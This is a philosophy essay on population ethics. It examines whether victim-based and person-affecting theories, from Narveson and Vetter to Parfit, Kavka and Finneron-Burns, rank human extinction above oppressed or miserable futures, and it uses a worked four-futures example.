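# When Ethics Based on Victims Ranks Human Extinction Above a Degraded Future

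## What it means to rank futures by their victims

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Some theories judge a future by the complaints that the people living in it could make. Someone with a miserable life has a complaint against whoever created her, while someone who never exists has none. This approach appeals to philosophers who deny that present people must make enormous sacrifices to increase the total happiness in the future. But a future with nobody in it contains no complaints, so theories meant to protect people seem to favour it even over a future that goes well for almost everyone. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this implication in *Do not go gentle*, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of what such theories claim about good lives. The question is hardest when the populated future is bad,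 such as a lasting tyranny or a world in which most lives hold more suffering than happiness.

### Lifetime welfare and its zero point

Lifetime welfare is how well a whole life goes for the person living it. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer, 2024) uses "happiness" for whatever helps to make a life worth living, from pleasure to friendship, and "suffering" for whatever does the opposite, so lifetime welfare is the balance between the two. The scale needs a zero point to separate lives worth living, which fall above it, from lives not worth living, which fall below it (Mogensen, 2023, *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*). A negative number means that the bad in a life outweighs the good. It does not mean that the person has less dignity or deserves less respect (Aaron, 2023, *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the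 Non-Identity Problem*).

It is much less clear where zero falls in practice. Mogensen gives the example of the American broiler chicken. Some writers think no farm animal has a worse life, but Norwood and Lusk, after reviewing the birds' living conditions, deny that broilers fall below zero. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by stipulating the welfare level of each life, which helps them compare principles but makes those principles harder to apply to real cases.

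### Complaints, and who can have them

A person-affecting view ties the value of an outcome, or the wrongness of an act, to its effects on particular people. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the field's agenda, put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem*, Melinda Roberts states it as a necessary condition: a choice is wrong, or makes one future worse than another, only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist in that future.

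Not every person-affecting view is about victims. Parfit later considered a principle on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and anyone who counts existence as a benefit can use it to favour large, happy populations. A victim-based theory is narrower, because only the complaints, harms or losses of the people who exist in an outcome count against it.

Pummer illustrates the thought with two buttons. One creates Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. The other creates Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. If nobody creates Eve, she never exists to object, and Pummer borrows the word "ghostly" for the complaints that people imagine on her behalf. Zeke, however, would exist if somebody created him, and he would have every reason to object.

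These verdicts make up the procreation asymmetry, the view that expected misery counts against creating a person, while expected happiness does not count in favour of a duty to create one. According to the philosopher Nils Holtug, quoted by Simon Knutsson, Jan Narveson defended the view in 1967 and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981.

Recent authors define "complaint" exactly, and Thornley compares two versions in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. For Joe Horton, a person can complain about an act if and only if she exists after it, does not consent to it, and fares worse under it than under some available alternative. Horton assumes that a bad life can be worse for someone than never existing. Philosophers who think this comparison makes no sense can instead treat a bad life as a separate ground of complaint, so long as the person need not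 have existed.

Abelard Podgorski defines complaints by comparing options in pairs. A person who exists under both options has a complaint against the one that leaves her worse off, equal in strength to the difference in her welfare. A person who exists under only one has a complaint against it if and only if her welfare there is negative, and the complaint is as strong as her welfare is far below zero. Nobody has a complaint against an option under which they do not exist.

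Horton and Podgorski both assess a life as a whole, whereas Pummer also considers the suffering within it. In his example, Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, so she has no overall complaint about being created. The six months still count against creating her from her point of view. Philosophers call a consideration like this, which others may outweigh, "pro tanto". Pummer does not conclude that creating Amy is wrong, because on his theory her happiness can make it permissible.

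Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the starting premise that people who never exist can have no claim on anyone. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, but defends the view that a loss counts against a future only if the person who bears it exists in that future. A victim-based theorist can therefore care about possible people. Zeke is merely possible until someone presses the button, but the misery he would then suffer counts against pressing it.

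The complaint approach has difficulty with choices that determine who will exist. Aaron imagines a choice between creating a person who would live happily to thirty and creating a different person who would live happily to seventy. Creating the second person seems morally preferable. But the first person would have no complaint about being created, because her life would be worth living and she would not otherwise have existed. This is the non-identity problem, and Aaron notes that several defenders of complaint-based theories, including Horton, concede that they cannot explain the intuition favoring the longer-lived person.

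The problem extends well beyond individual parents. Any large policy changes when people conceive and with whom. In Pummer's climate example, two policies would lead to entirely different people being alive two centuries later. Political orders have the same effect. A woman born under a two-hundred-year-old tyranny cannot say she would have been better off had it never arisen, because her parents would almost certainly never have met.

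### Better futures and required acts

A ranking orders futures from better to worse, which is a separate matter from what anyone has a duty to do about them. Mogensen assumes that the ranking has some bearing on duty and leaves open what else does. Pummer gives it a much smaller role. In his view, an act is never a duty merely because it would improve the world. A passer-by must save a drowning child because of the objection the child could make to being left to die. His theory is about acts, and he draws no conclusion from it about which outcomes are better.

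The procreation asymmetry can likewise be a claim about wrongness, reasons or value, as Thornley distinguishes them, and only the claim about value ranks futures. In Mogensen's formulation of that claim, adding a life with welfare below zero makes an outcome worse, while adding one with welfare above zero makes it neither better nor worse, other things equal.

Roberts sets out the possible rankings for the simplest case, which compares two worlds. Present people have welfare of +10 in both, but they have successors in only one, and all those successors also have +10. Anti-natalists rank the world without successors higher. McMahan ranks it lower and holds that extinction is the worst outcome practically possible. Roberts ranks neither world above the other, provided that no available outcome is even better for the successors.

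Her verdict seems moderate when everyone is happy, but it becomes awkward when some of the successors are not. If good lives add nothing to a future's value and bad lives reduce it, a single bad life seems enough to make the world without successors rank higher.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. David Benatar, the best-known living anti-natalist, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. Torres reports that almost no advocate of extinction has endorsed killing everyone.

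The distinction matters especially to contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, examines four possible reasons for thinking extinction wrong: the people it would prevent from being born, the loss of rational life and civilization, the pain or death of existing people, and psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Someone who kills the last generation clearly wrongs its members, whatever the value of the world they leave behind. A philosopher can therefore rank an empty future above a populated one and still condemn anyone who would kill to bring it about. The comparisons that follow mostly concern the resulting futures, and they hold the lives of present people fixed so that killing does not affect the ranking.

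### Four futures

In the example used throughout, present people fare equally well in every future, so the futures differ only in who comes afterwards. Empty has no further people, while Mixed, Oppressed and Miserable each have 1,000. Unless stated otherwise, these are different individuals in each future.

| Future | Further people and their lifetime welfare | Total happiness | Total suffering | Total welfare |
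|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mixed | 999 at +6 (7 happiness, 1 suffering); 1 at −4 (1 happiness, 5 suffering) | 6,994 | 1,004 | 5,990 |
| Oppressed | 1,000 at +2 (5 happiness, 3 suffering), under permanent domination | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Empty | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miserable | 900 at −3 (1 happiness, 4 suffering); 100 at +8 (9 happiness, 1 suffering) | 1,800 | 3,700 | −1,900 |

Mixed is a good future with one person whose life is not worth living. In Oppressed, everyone has a life worth living, but nobody will ever be free. In Miserable, 900 of the 1,000 people have lives not worth living, while the other 100 have the best lives in the example. The example leaves out animals, which is a real simplification because, as Mogensen points out, human extinction would not necessarily minimise suffering once other creatures are counted.

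The rows are ordered as total utilitarianism ranks them. On this theory, the value of a future is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone in it, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ. Present people add the same amount to every sum, so the totals here leave them out. Mixed ranks first with 999 × 6 − 4 = 5,990, since the one miserable life subtracts less than any one of the other lives adds. Oppressed follows at 2,000, then Empty at 0. Miserable comes last at −1,900, because the hundred excellent lives add 800 and the nine hundred bad ones subtract 2,700.

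Total utilitarianism is a baseline here, but it has its own problems. It handles the non-identity problem easily, since seventy happy years outweigh thirty no matter who lives them. But by the same reasoning, as Aaron observes, there is always a moral reason to bring more happy lives into the world, which contradicts the procreation asymmetry. A larger population can also make up for a lower quality of life. If Oppressed had 2,996 people instead of 1,000, its total would be 5,992, just ahead of Mixed. In the extreme case, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion," a vast population with lives barely worth living outranks a smaller one whose members live very well.

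A bare tally of complaints produces a different order. None of the philosophers above offers such a tally as a complete theory, but it shows where the puzzle comes from. If we compare each populated future with Empty using Podgorski's measure, Mixed contains one complaint, of strength 4. Miserable contains 900 complaints of strength 3, or 2,700 in all. Oppressed contains none, because everyone in it has positive welfare. Empty and Oppressed therefore tie for first, and Mixed ranks below Oppressed, a world of permanent domination, because of one person's complaint.

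Oppressed ranks lower if we count the suffering inside every life, as Pummer does when he looks for pro tanto complaints. The scores are then 0 for Empty, 1,004 for Mixed, 3,000 for Oppressed and 3,700 for Miserable. No populated future ranks above Empty under either way of counting.

### Two kinds of degraded future

Oppressed and Miserable are both degraded futures, in that many of their people are oppressed or suffer, but they are bad in different ways. Writing on existential risk tends to group such cases together. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) lists "unrecoverable dystopia" beside extinction as a way humanity could lose its potential, and describes a civilization that survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Oppressed fits that description fairly well, but Miserable has negative value, at least by the utilitarian sum.

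Ord also divides dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them. According to a summary on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, a dystopia is undesired if none of them want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most or all do. These categories describe support for a system, not how well people live under it, so people might welcome a system that makes them miserable or hate one under which they live fairly well.

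The line between lives above and below zero matters greatly to a victim-based theory. If only people whose lives fall below zero have a complaint about being created, Miserable has 900 victims and Oppressed has none. People in Oppressed do have complaints against their rulers, who could free them. It is harder to show that they also have a complaint about being brought into such a world, because the non-identity problem usually blocks any appeal to a freer life that the same people might have had. A theorist who wants to count Oppressed as worse than Empty has to rely on the suffering within each life or hold that domination wrongs a person even when her life is worth living.

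## The first arguments that avoiding misery favours extinction, 1967 to 1984

The modern debate grew out of a defence of utilitarianism. Critics had objected that the theory obliges people to have as many children as they can, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the critics had misread Bentham and Mill, who wanted everyone who exists to be as happy as possible. That aim leaves open how many people there should be.

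### Narveson on making people happy

Narveson reads classical utilitarianism as holding that an act can be a duty only because of its effects on other people, so anyone who asserts a duty must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. He accepts that a birth's indirect effects on parents, neighbours and taxpayers may be reasons for or against it, but he denies that the child's own happiness can be a reason in favour.

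Narveson gives the example of an imaginary country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The Fervians have no reason to celebrate, since the average rises only because the king now calculates it over a different group. He thinks a couple make the same mistake if they claim to increase the general happiness by having a happy child. Being born does not make the child happier, since the child had no earlier state to improve on, and it can make other people happier only through indirect effects.

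The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had confessed to preferring a universe of two million happy beings over one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson treats this preference as a matter of taste. He points out that people ought to keep their promises but have no duty to make as many promises as possible. In his view, they likewise have duties to whoever exists, but no duty to create more people to whom they would owe duties.

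Misery differs from happiness here because of the logical form of general duties. The duty to relieve suffering has the form "for every person *y*, if *y* is suffering, relieve *y*'s suffering". Someone can comply by relieving *y*'s suffering, but she also complies if no one is suffering. She breaches the duty only if an actual person suffers and she fails to help. A couple who decline to have a happy child therefore breach no duty, because no child of theirs goes without happiness. A couple who knowingly have a child with a painful hereditary disease do breach a duty, because the child suffers and they could have prevented it. So if people can predict that a child would be miserable, they have a duty not to have it.

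This argument may prove too much. Narveson noticed that a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid having any child who fell short of that, as almost every child would. He took this as a reason to deny that there is such a duty. He did not apply the same test to the duty to relieve suffering, although every child suffers at some point and parents could prevent all of that suffering by not conceiving.

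At the end of the paper he asks whether a universe containing people is morally better than one without them, and answers that it is not. He does not claim that it is worse.

Narveson (1973), in *Moral problems of population*, put the position into a slogan that philosophers still quote: "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Parfit (1976), in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, summarises Narveson's main claim as the view that a moral principle should tell us to do what affects people for the better, and not simply to increase happiness. He objected that such a principle gives the distant future no weight. A policy might slightly raise the quality of life for three generations and then ruin it for their successors. Because of the non-identity problem, the policy would make none of those successors worse off, so it would be right under this principle.

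### Vetter's table

Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, applied Narveson's verdicts on the happy and the miserable child to the usual case, in which parents do not know which they will have.

| | The child would be happy | The child would be unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Have the child | No duty fulfilled or broken | Duty broken |
| Do not have the child | No duty fulfilled or broken | Duty fulfilled |

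If the child would be happy, having it and not having it are equally good, but if the child would be unhappy, not having it is better. Decision theorists say that remaining childless dominates, because it is at least as good in both cases and better in one. The argument works however small the chance of misery is, and no parent can rule misery out entirely. Vetter concludes that, as far as the child's own happiness goes, it is always morally preferable not to have children, and he maintains this recommendation after taking the parents' happiness into account. His conclusion does not amount to a duty to remain childless, because "preferable" is weaker than "obligatory".

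The result for Mixed depends heavily on the left-hand column. Suppose a thousand couples each run a one-in-a-thousand risk that their child's lifetime welfare will be −4 instead of +6. If happy lives count for nothing, the expected value of each birth is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (−4) = −0.004, and each couple does better not to have a child. If happy lives count in full, the expected value is 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × (−4) = +5.99.

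If everyone acted on this preference, humanity would die out within a lifetime. T. L. S. Sprigge, discussing Narveson's paper in 1968, thought it absurd for a theory to imply that having children is almost bound to be wrong. Vetter, in a passage that Knutsson quotes, refused to make "the admissibility of producing children a condition of adequacy for any ethics". In a second paper, *Utilitarianism and new generations*, Vetter (1971) went further. He denied that the existence of mankind has value in itself and gave an early and unusually direct statement of what an empty future would avoid: "if mankind ceases to exist, all suffering is extinguished perfectly".

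Narveson replied early to Vetter in "Sterility and Utility". Decades later, having abandoned utilitarianism, he gave up both of the verdicts on which the table depends. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he accepts that a child's prospects of a good life are a reason to have it, although he still denies that existence benefits the child. This reason breaks the tie in the left-hand column. He also denies that expected misery is enough to rule out conception, since before conception there is nobody to harm, but he makes an exception for a baby who would foreseeably have a horrible disease and soon die of it. He thinks society may interfere only when a birth would be bad for actual people. The essay addresses Benatar, not Vetter, but it rejects the premises of Vetter's argument and weakens the 1967 paper's objection to conceiving children who would be miserable.

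### Sikora's survivors

In *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?*, Sikora (1978) used the near-certainty of some misery to argue the opposite. The essay appeared in a collection that McMahan (1981) reviewed at length in *Problems of Population Theory*.

In one of Sikora's cases, nuclear war has devastated the world and left the survivors sterile, with lives barely worth living. They can repopulate the planet by raising a large batch of test-tube babies, who would live quite happily, but they would have to make some sacrifices to do so. Under a theory that never requires people to make sacrifices so that others may exist, the survivors may refuse. Sikora finds this as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion, the usual objection to total utilitarianism.

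McMahan thinks the case is weaker than it looks. The survivors have so little that the sacrifice would push their lives below zero, so excusing them hardly seems repugnant. Humanity also dies out if they refuse, and some readers may think people must make sacrifices to prevent extinction without thinking they must do so whenever more happy people could exist. McMahan suggests removing the threat of extinction by supposing that the world would slowly refill without any sacrifice. The demand to fill it quickly then loses much of its appeal.

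Sikora's other argument, which does not depend on a sacrifice, is that any large group of new people will almost certainly include some whose lives are wretched. If one life in a thousand is wretched and the risks are independent, a group of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such life, and a group of 10,000 has a chance above 99.99 per cent. The wretched lives count against creating the group. If the happy lives don't count in its favour, creating any large group is wrong unless others benefit. Sikora calls that absurd, so he rejects the premise that creating happy people has no positive value but keeps the premise that creating miserable people is bad. Nils Holtug later turned the argument into a choice between extinction and a repopulated Earth where one person in every 100,000 is miserable.

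McMahan replies that Sikora sometimes forgets the condition "other things being equal". In practice many people want children, and satisfying that wish could justify creating a group that includes some wretched lives. This reply conflicts with Vetter's claim that his recommendation holds even when parents' happiness is counted. But McMahan concedes that the argument keeps some force when existing people neither gain nor lose. He too finds it implausible that creating a large and mostly happy group would be wrong in that case.

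In a footnote McMahan offers two smaller versions of the argument that he thinks may be more compelling. Every child will suffer at times, so unless the happiness in her life can cancel the suffering, having her is wrong, other things being equal. And every child runs some small risk of a life not worth living, so unless the much larger chance of a good life can weigh against that risk, having any child is wrong. The second version is essentially Vetter's reasoning, but McMahan treats the conclusion as a reason to reject a premise. In both versions he adds that if happiness can cancel suffering or risk, it should also count as a reason for having the child. Later defenders of the asymmetry have concentrated on resisting that step.

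### McMahan names the asymmetry and doubts it

When McMahan named the asymmetry, he stated it as a claim about reasons for acting, and he allowed that a life worth living might give a relatively weak reason to conceive someone. He granted that both halves of the asymmetry accord with common sense, but he could not find a theory that supports them without serious drawbacks.

Narveson held that conception can neither benefit nor harm the person conceived. This explains why nobody has to create a happy child, but it also implies that conception does not harm a miserable child. McMahan suspects that Narveson was relying on a different idea, that an act is wrong only if there is or will be some actual person for whom it is worse, whom McMahan calls a "complainant". If conception can harm, this requirement supports both halves of the asymmetry, as with Pummer's Eve and Zeke, but it also raises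 the non-identity problem.

Dropping the requirement of a complainant avoids that problem but brings back another. On what McMahan calls the broad version, an act can be worse for people because another act would have been better for people, even if those who would have gained never exist. He argues that conception benefits or harms someone according to the overall balance of good and bad in her later life. The broad version then gives the same verdicts as total utilitarianism, including the repugnant conclusion. McMahan wanted to avoid that conclusion while agreeing with Sikora about the large, mostly happy group, but he found no theory that did both.

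He has since rejected the view that a child's expected happiness gives no reason to create her. Roberts reconstructs one of his arguments as an appeal to parity, that if a miserable child's interests matter before anyone has decided whether she will exist, a happy child's interests should matter too. Roberts rejects the parallel because she holds that a loss counts against a future only if the person who suffers it exists in that future. On her view, the miserable child's loss from existing counts, but the happy child's loss from never existing does not.

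### Parfit's child and his two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit illustrated the asymmetry with two examples. The Wretched Child would have so many diseases that he would never develop, would live only a few years, and would suffer considerable pain. His life would be worse than nothing. The Happy Child would have a life well worth living. Most people think it would be wrong to have the Wretched Child and that nobody has a duty to have the Happy Child.

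Near the end of the book Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the second war would prevent nearly all the history that civilization could have had. Utilitarians can object to the loss of happiness, which Beard and Kaczmarek describe as the most common basis for making the prevention of extinction a global priority. Parfit thought people who care little for total happiness could object to the loss of future science, art and moral progress.

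The deaths alone cannot account for this judgment. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly and before their time, and that the main difference seems to be that others will survive them. If future happiness counts for nothing, the difference has to be explained some other way. On a theory where only welfare matters, the second war adds a fixed loss, the deaths of the last one per cent, and prevents every miserable life that their descendants would have lived. Over a long enough future, the prevented misery could exceed the loss, and the war that kills everyone would be the better of the two.

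Parfit's judgment depends on the survivors' descendants having good prospects. If they would live as people do in Miserable, the utilitarian reason for preferring the first war becomes a reason against it. Roberts raises a similar worry about McMahan's later claim that extinction is the worst outcome practically possible. That claim seems to imply that survival is better even when it makes life much worse for many people.

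### The additive asymmetry and the four futures

The asymmetry can rank futures only if it is a claim about value, which is how Holtug reads it in a passage that Knutsson (2015) quotes. The simplest such ranking adds up the welfare of all lives with negative welfare and counts every other life as zero. The value of a future is then min(*u*₁, 0) + min(*u*₂, 0) + … + min(*u*ₙ, 0), where each *u* is one person's lifetime welfare and "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers.

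The scores are the earlier complaint tallies with a minus sign: 0 for both Empty and Oppressed, −4 for Mixed and −2,700 for Miserable. Here, however, they measure how good each future is.

Empty therefore ranks above Mixed, as Vetter's reasoning suggests. No number of good lives can change this. Mixed would still score −4 if it had 999 billion happy people instead of 999, or if everyone except the victim were at +600. A single life at −0.01 would be enough to rank Mixed below Empty.

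The formula also ranks Oppressed above Mixed, which may be harder to accept. In Mixed, 999 people live three times as well as people do in Oppressed, and there is no permanent domination, but only the one miserable life affects the ranking. A defender might attribute our resistance to the first ranking to a sentimental attachment to the human species, but that cannot explain our resistance to the second, because humanity survives in both Oppressed and Mixed.

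One can resist both rankings by denying that a theory of this kind ranks whole futures. McMahan observes that person-affecting theories concern what acts and events do to people and supply no standard for judging possible worlds apart from their histories. Narveson's 1967 paper, which is mostly about duties, fits that description fairly well, but Vetter's praise for a world without suffering does not. Philosophers who want to keep both the asymmetry and a ranking of futures have generally given up simple addition.

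## Whether oppressed people can complain of having been created, 1982 to the present

Simple addition gives Oppressed the same score as Empty, which seems to leave out the domination. A victim-based theory can count the domination only if people living under it have a complaint that does not depend on their lives being worse than nothing. Since the early 1980s, philosophers have looked for such a complaint, mostly by arguing that an act can wrong someone without making her worse off.

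### Kavka's slave child

Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, described a couple who sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave, in return for $50,000. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells the story so that the couple get a yacht and the child's master is fairly enlightened. The child grows up to have a life worth living and does not wish he had never existed.

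Nothing the couple could have done would have been better for this child. They could have remained childless, or refused the contract and had a child of their own. But as Roberts explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a child conceived outside the contract would very probably have been a different person. Kavka still thought the couple's conduct outrageous, and it seems outrageous because of what it does to the enslaved child.

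Kavka's explanation uses the idea of a restricted life, which is seriously deficient in some major respect that usually makes human lives valuable but can still be worth living. Kavka proposed that social conditions are undesirable in themselves to the extent that people in them live restricted lives. He also extended Kant's rule against using people merely as a means to forbid creating them merely as a means. The couple break the extended rule because they have the child only for the money. Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, sufficiency and exploitation*, later drew three principles about creating people from Kavka's article and used them to treat the non-identity problem as one of distributive justice.

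Kavka's two proposals have different consequences for Oppressed. If restricted lives make conditions undesirable, Empty is better in that respect, because Oppressed contains 1,000 such lives and Empty contains none. But this proposal does not require a victim, since the conditions in a society can be undesirable even if nobody in it could complain of having been created. The rule against using people does involve a victim, but it applies only when somebody creates people in order to exploit them. Rulers who bred subjects for their labour would break the rule, but a couple under the same rulers who had children because they wanted a family would not.

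### Parfit's letter-writer and Woodward's airline

Another explanation of the wrong is that the slave has a right to freedom and the couple created him knowing that nobody would respect it. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, considers this kind of explanation for a milder case. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Perhaps she violates her son's right to a good start. She could never have fulfilled that right, but an objector can reply that it is wrong to create someone with a right that nobody can fulfil.

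Parfit answers by citing a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote in anger. His early years had been hard, but his life was now well worth living, and he found it outrageous to suggest that it would have been better if he had never existed. Parfit thinks such a man could say "I waive this right", which would undermine any objection based on what his mother did to him. He compares the man to someone who has a right to privacy but asks a woman to marry him. If she accepts, she does not violate his right, because he has waived it for her.

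Parfit allows that, unlike the letter-writer, some people whose quality of life is much lower because earlier generations used up resources might not waive their rights, so the appeal to rights "may provide some objection". But he thinks the main objection is that the girl should have waited because she could then have given some other child a better start. He generalises this into the claim that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This claim ranks Oppressed below a future of 1,000 free and happier people, but it does not apply to the comparison between Oppressed and Empty, because their populations differ in size.

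James Woodward replied in "The Non-Identity Problem" (*Ethics*, 1986). In his best-known example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life and so served his interests overall, but the airline still violated his right to equal treatment. Woodward also mentions the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who believed that his imprisonment in Nazi concentration camps had deepened his understanding of life. Even if Frankl gained on balance, his captors wronged him. Woodward concludes that rights protect particular interests, and that a benefit to a person's other interests does not cancel a violation.

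The airline example also weakens the appeal to waivers. Smith may be glad that he missed the flight, but his gladness doesn't show that the airline treated him properly, and it isn't permission. In Parfit's marriage example, the man gives up his privacy before his wife does anything to intrude on it, while the letter-writer speaks decades after his mother's decision. Seana Shiffrin later built a wider argument about procreation on the fact that no one can consent to being created. The letter-writer is also giving up a complaint about a disadvantage that is over, whereas a slave who is glad to be alive can forgive his parents and still demand his freedom.

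But Smith's case differs from the slave child's because the airline could have respected his right by selling him a ticket, whereas Kavka's couple, once they had signed, could avoid the violation only by not having the child. Woodward's example shows that an act can violate someone's right even if it benefits him overall. To conclude that the couple violate the child's rights by conceiving it, one also needs the premise that it is wrong to create someone whose rights one knows others will violate. Narveson's comparison with promises gives this premise some support, because it is wrong to make a promise that one knows nobody will keep.

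Other philosophers have separated wronging from harming. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, emphasise claims that one person can press directly against another. On their account, someone who violates a claim discounts it, whether he intends the violation or merely foresees it as a side effect. Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, uses Kant's moral philosophy rather than an appeal to rights to explain how creating a person can wrong her without harming her.

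### How contractualists assess an act that creates its own victim

The fullest development of this idea uses the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon. To decide whether an act is wrong, a contractualist compares the objections people could make to a principle permitting it with those they could make to a principle forbidding it. Only personal objections count, so neither the value of a landscape nor the sum of many people's small burdens can be a ground for rejecting a principle. But the objections need not concern welfare. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, a doctoral thesis that shares its title with her 2024 book, lists being singled out for a lower moral status and having no control over one's own body. Both describe life in Oppressed fairly well.

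Rahul Kumar argued in "Who Can Be Wronged?" (2003) that contractualists can escape the non-identity problem because they do not need to know which individual will exist. In later papers he developed this into an account of types of person. Employers and employees can work out what they owe each other from the interests that people in those roles generally have. Similarly, present people can work out what they owe to anyone who will live in a depleted or dangerous world. If they ignore those interests, whoever turns out to fit the description can complain that present people wronged her. Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018) extends the account to policies that merely risk serious harm. A reckless driver who narrowly misses a parent and child has still wronged them by exposing them to danger.

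Finneron-Burns accepts Kumar's conclusion but sees a gap in it. If the interests of a type include an interest in existing, someone who owes her existence to a bad policy would have a strong reason to accept that policy. She therefore argues, for three reasons, that existing is not one of those interests. First, nobody has the standpoint of non-existence, so there is no one in that position to whom a principle could be justified. Second, existing is a precondition of having interests, so it cannot be one of them. Third, almost every choice affects who will later exist. If people could reject a principle because it prevented their existence, somebody could reject every principle, including one that lets people go for walks.

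Once existence is set aside as a consideration, a person can reject a principle that led to her own conception if it leaves her with a sufficiently bad life. The people who acted on the principle cannot defend themselves by pointing out that she would not otherwise exist. Finneron-Burns adds that giving her existence was not their reason for acting. A generation that uses up resources does so for its own gain, without knowing which individuals will exist as a result. Kavka's couple likewise acted to get $50,000, not to benefit their child.

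Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, doubts that an appeal to types of people can ground a complaint in non-identity cases. On one reading, the type itself has the objection. But a reason is always a reason for some actual person, and in these cases the actual person seems to lack the complaint that belongs to her type. If a particular employee's interests are quite unlike those of employees in general, her own interests should settle what her employer owes her. On the other reading, an actual person objects that the principle is bad for people of her type. Martin argues that this too conflicts with Scanlon's theory. Scanlon has said that the relevant objections come from a position, not a particular individual, but he added that he had no worked-out view of the matter.

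Much of the slave's case survives this criticism. He has an ordinary objection to a principle that permits his master to keep him, because under the alternative principle he would exist and be free. Only his complaint about being conceived depends on the types. One way to maintain that conceiving him was wrong is to say that the couple act wrongly without wronging the child. Martin attributes a reading of contractualism along these lines to Katz, and objects that it can no longer support the claim that future people are wronged. This would be a more serious problem for a victim-based theory, since the wrong would no longer have a victim.

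### Standing to object to extinction

Finneron-Burns excludes existence from everyone's reasons, including those of the never-born as well as the oppressed. If people decide to have no more children, someone who would otherwise have lived happily cannot object that the decision kept her from existing. Her happiness might still have impersonal value, but that gives nobody a ground for rejecting a principle. Finneron-Burns therefore admits only the objections of people alive at the time.

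Finneron-Burns imagines a principle that would end humanity by making everyone abstain from procreation or undergo sterilisation, while raising each person's material welfare. People could still reject it, because it takes away control of their bodies and stops some of them from having the children they want. Sterilising people secretly and painlessly would also be wrong, because it would disrespect them even if they never found out. An asteroid strike would not itself be a wrong, but people who could have deflected the asteroid and did nothing might have acted wrongly. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would not be wrong, though Finneron-Burns struggles to imagine this happening.

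Torres classes contractualism as an "equivalence view", on which everything wrong with extinction lies in how it comes about. Such a view gives no weight to the state of being extinct, so it does not recommend extinction. A preference for Empty arises only when this indifference to people who never exist is combined with the complaints of people who do. Finneron-Burns accepts that people who never exist cannot object to anything. She also argues that people could reject a principle allowing a population so large that everyone has a poor quality of life, because modest limits on family size would be a small burden by comparison. People with poor lives can therefore object to the principle that led to their existence.

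Present people's lives are the same in all four futures, so nobody is left to object to Empty, while all 1,000 people in Oppressed have something to object to.

Beard and Kaczmarek would object at the first stage, since they reject the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. Finneron-Burns's own argument also contains a tension. To explain why nobody has a duty to have a happy child, she weighs the parents' loss of autonomy against the child's good life, which she describes as an admissible but weaker reason. But if the never-born have no standing, the good life they would have had should not count as a reason at all. If it does count, a principle permitting extinction faces at least one objection, which might prevail where present people would lose little by having children.

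### Complaints against rulers and complaints against birth

Even if the never-born have no claims, it does not follow that oppressed people can complain of existing. A woman in Oppressed can demand that her rulers free her, and if they refuse, they wrong her as the airline wronged Smith. But she would not get the freedom she demands in Empty, because she would never exist.

Her complaint against the founders of the regime faces the non-identity problem. Roberts describes the same difficulty about historic injustices such as American slavery and the Holocaust, where some philosophers doubt that people can claim compensation for a wrong without which they would not have existed. Woodward's argument supports her complaint if the founders foresaw that their regime would deny later people their rights. But the complaint it supports is against founding a tyranny when people could have founded a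 free society instead, so it does not yet favour a world with nobody in it.

The case for Empty requires the claim that an oppressed person's parents acted wrongly by having her. A principle from Finneron-Burns might imply this. She thinks it is wrong to create a child who will have a "very bad" life if the parents can prevent it with a small or moderate sacrifice. She calls a life "very bad" if it is only barely worth living, as when a person has hardly enough food, a painful disease or no loving relationships. She thinks even giving up biological children can be a moderate sacrifice, because most of the value of parenthood comes from raising children, and couples can still adopt.

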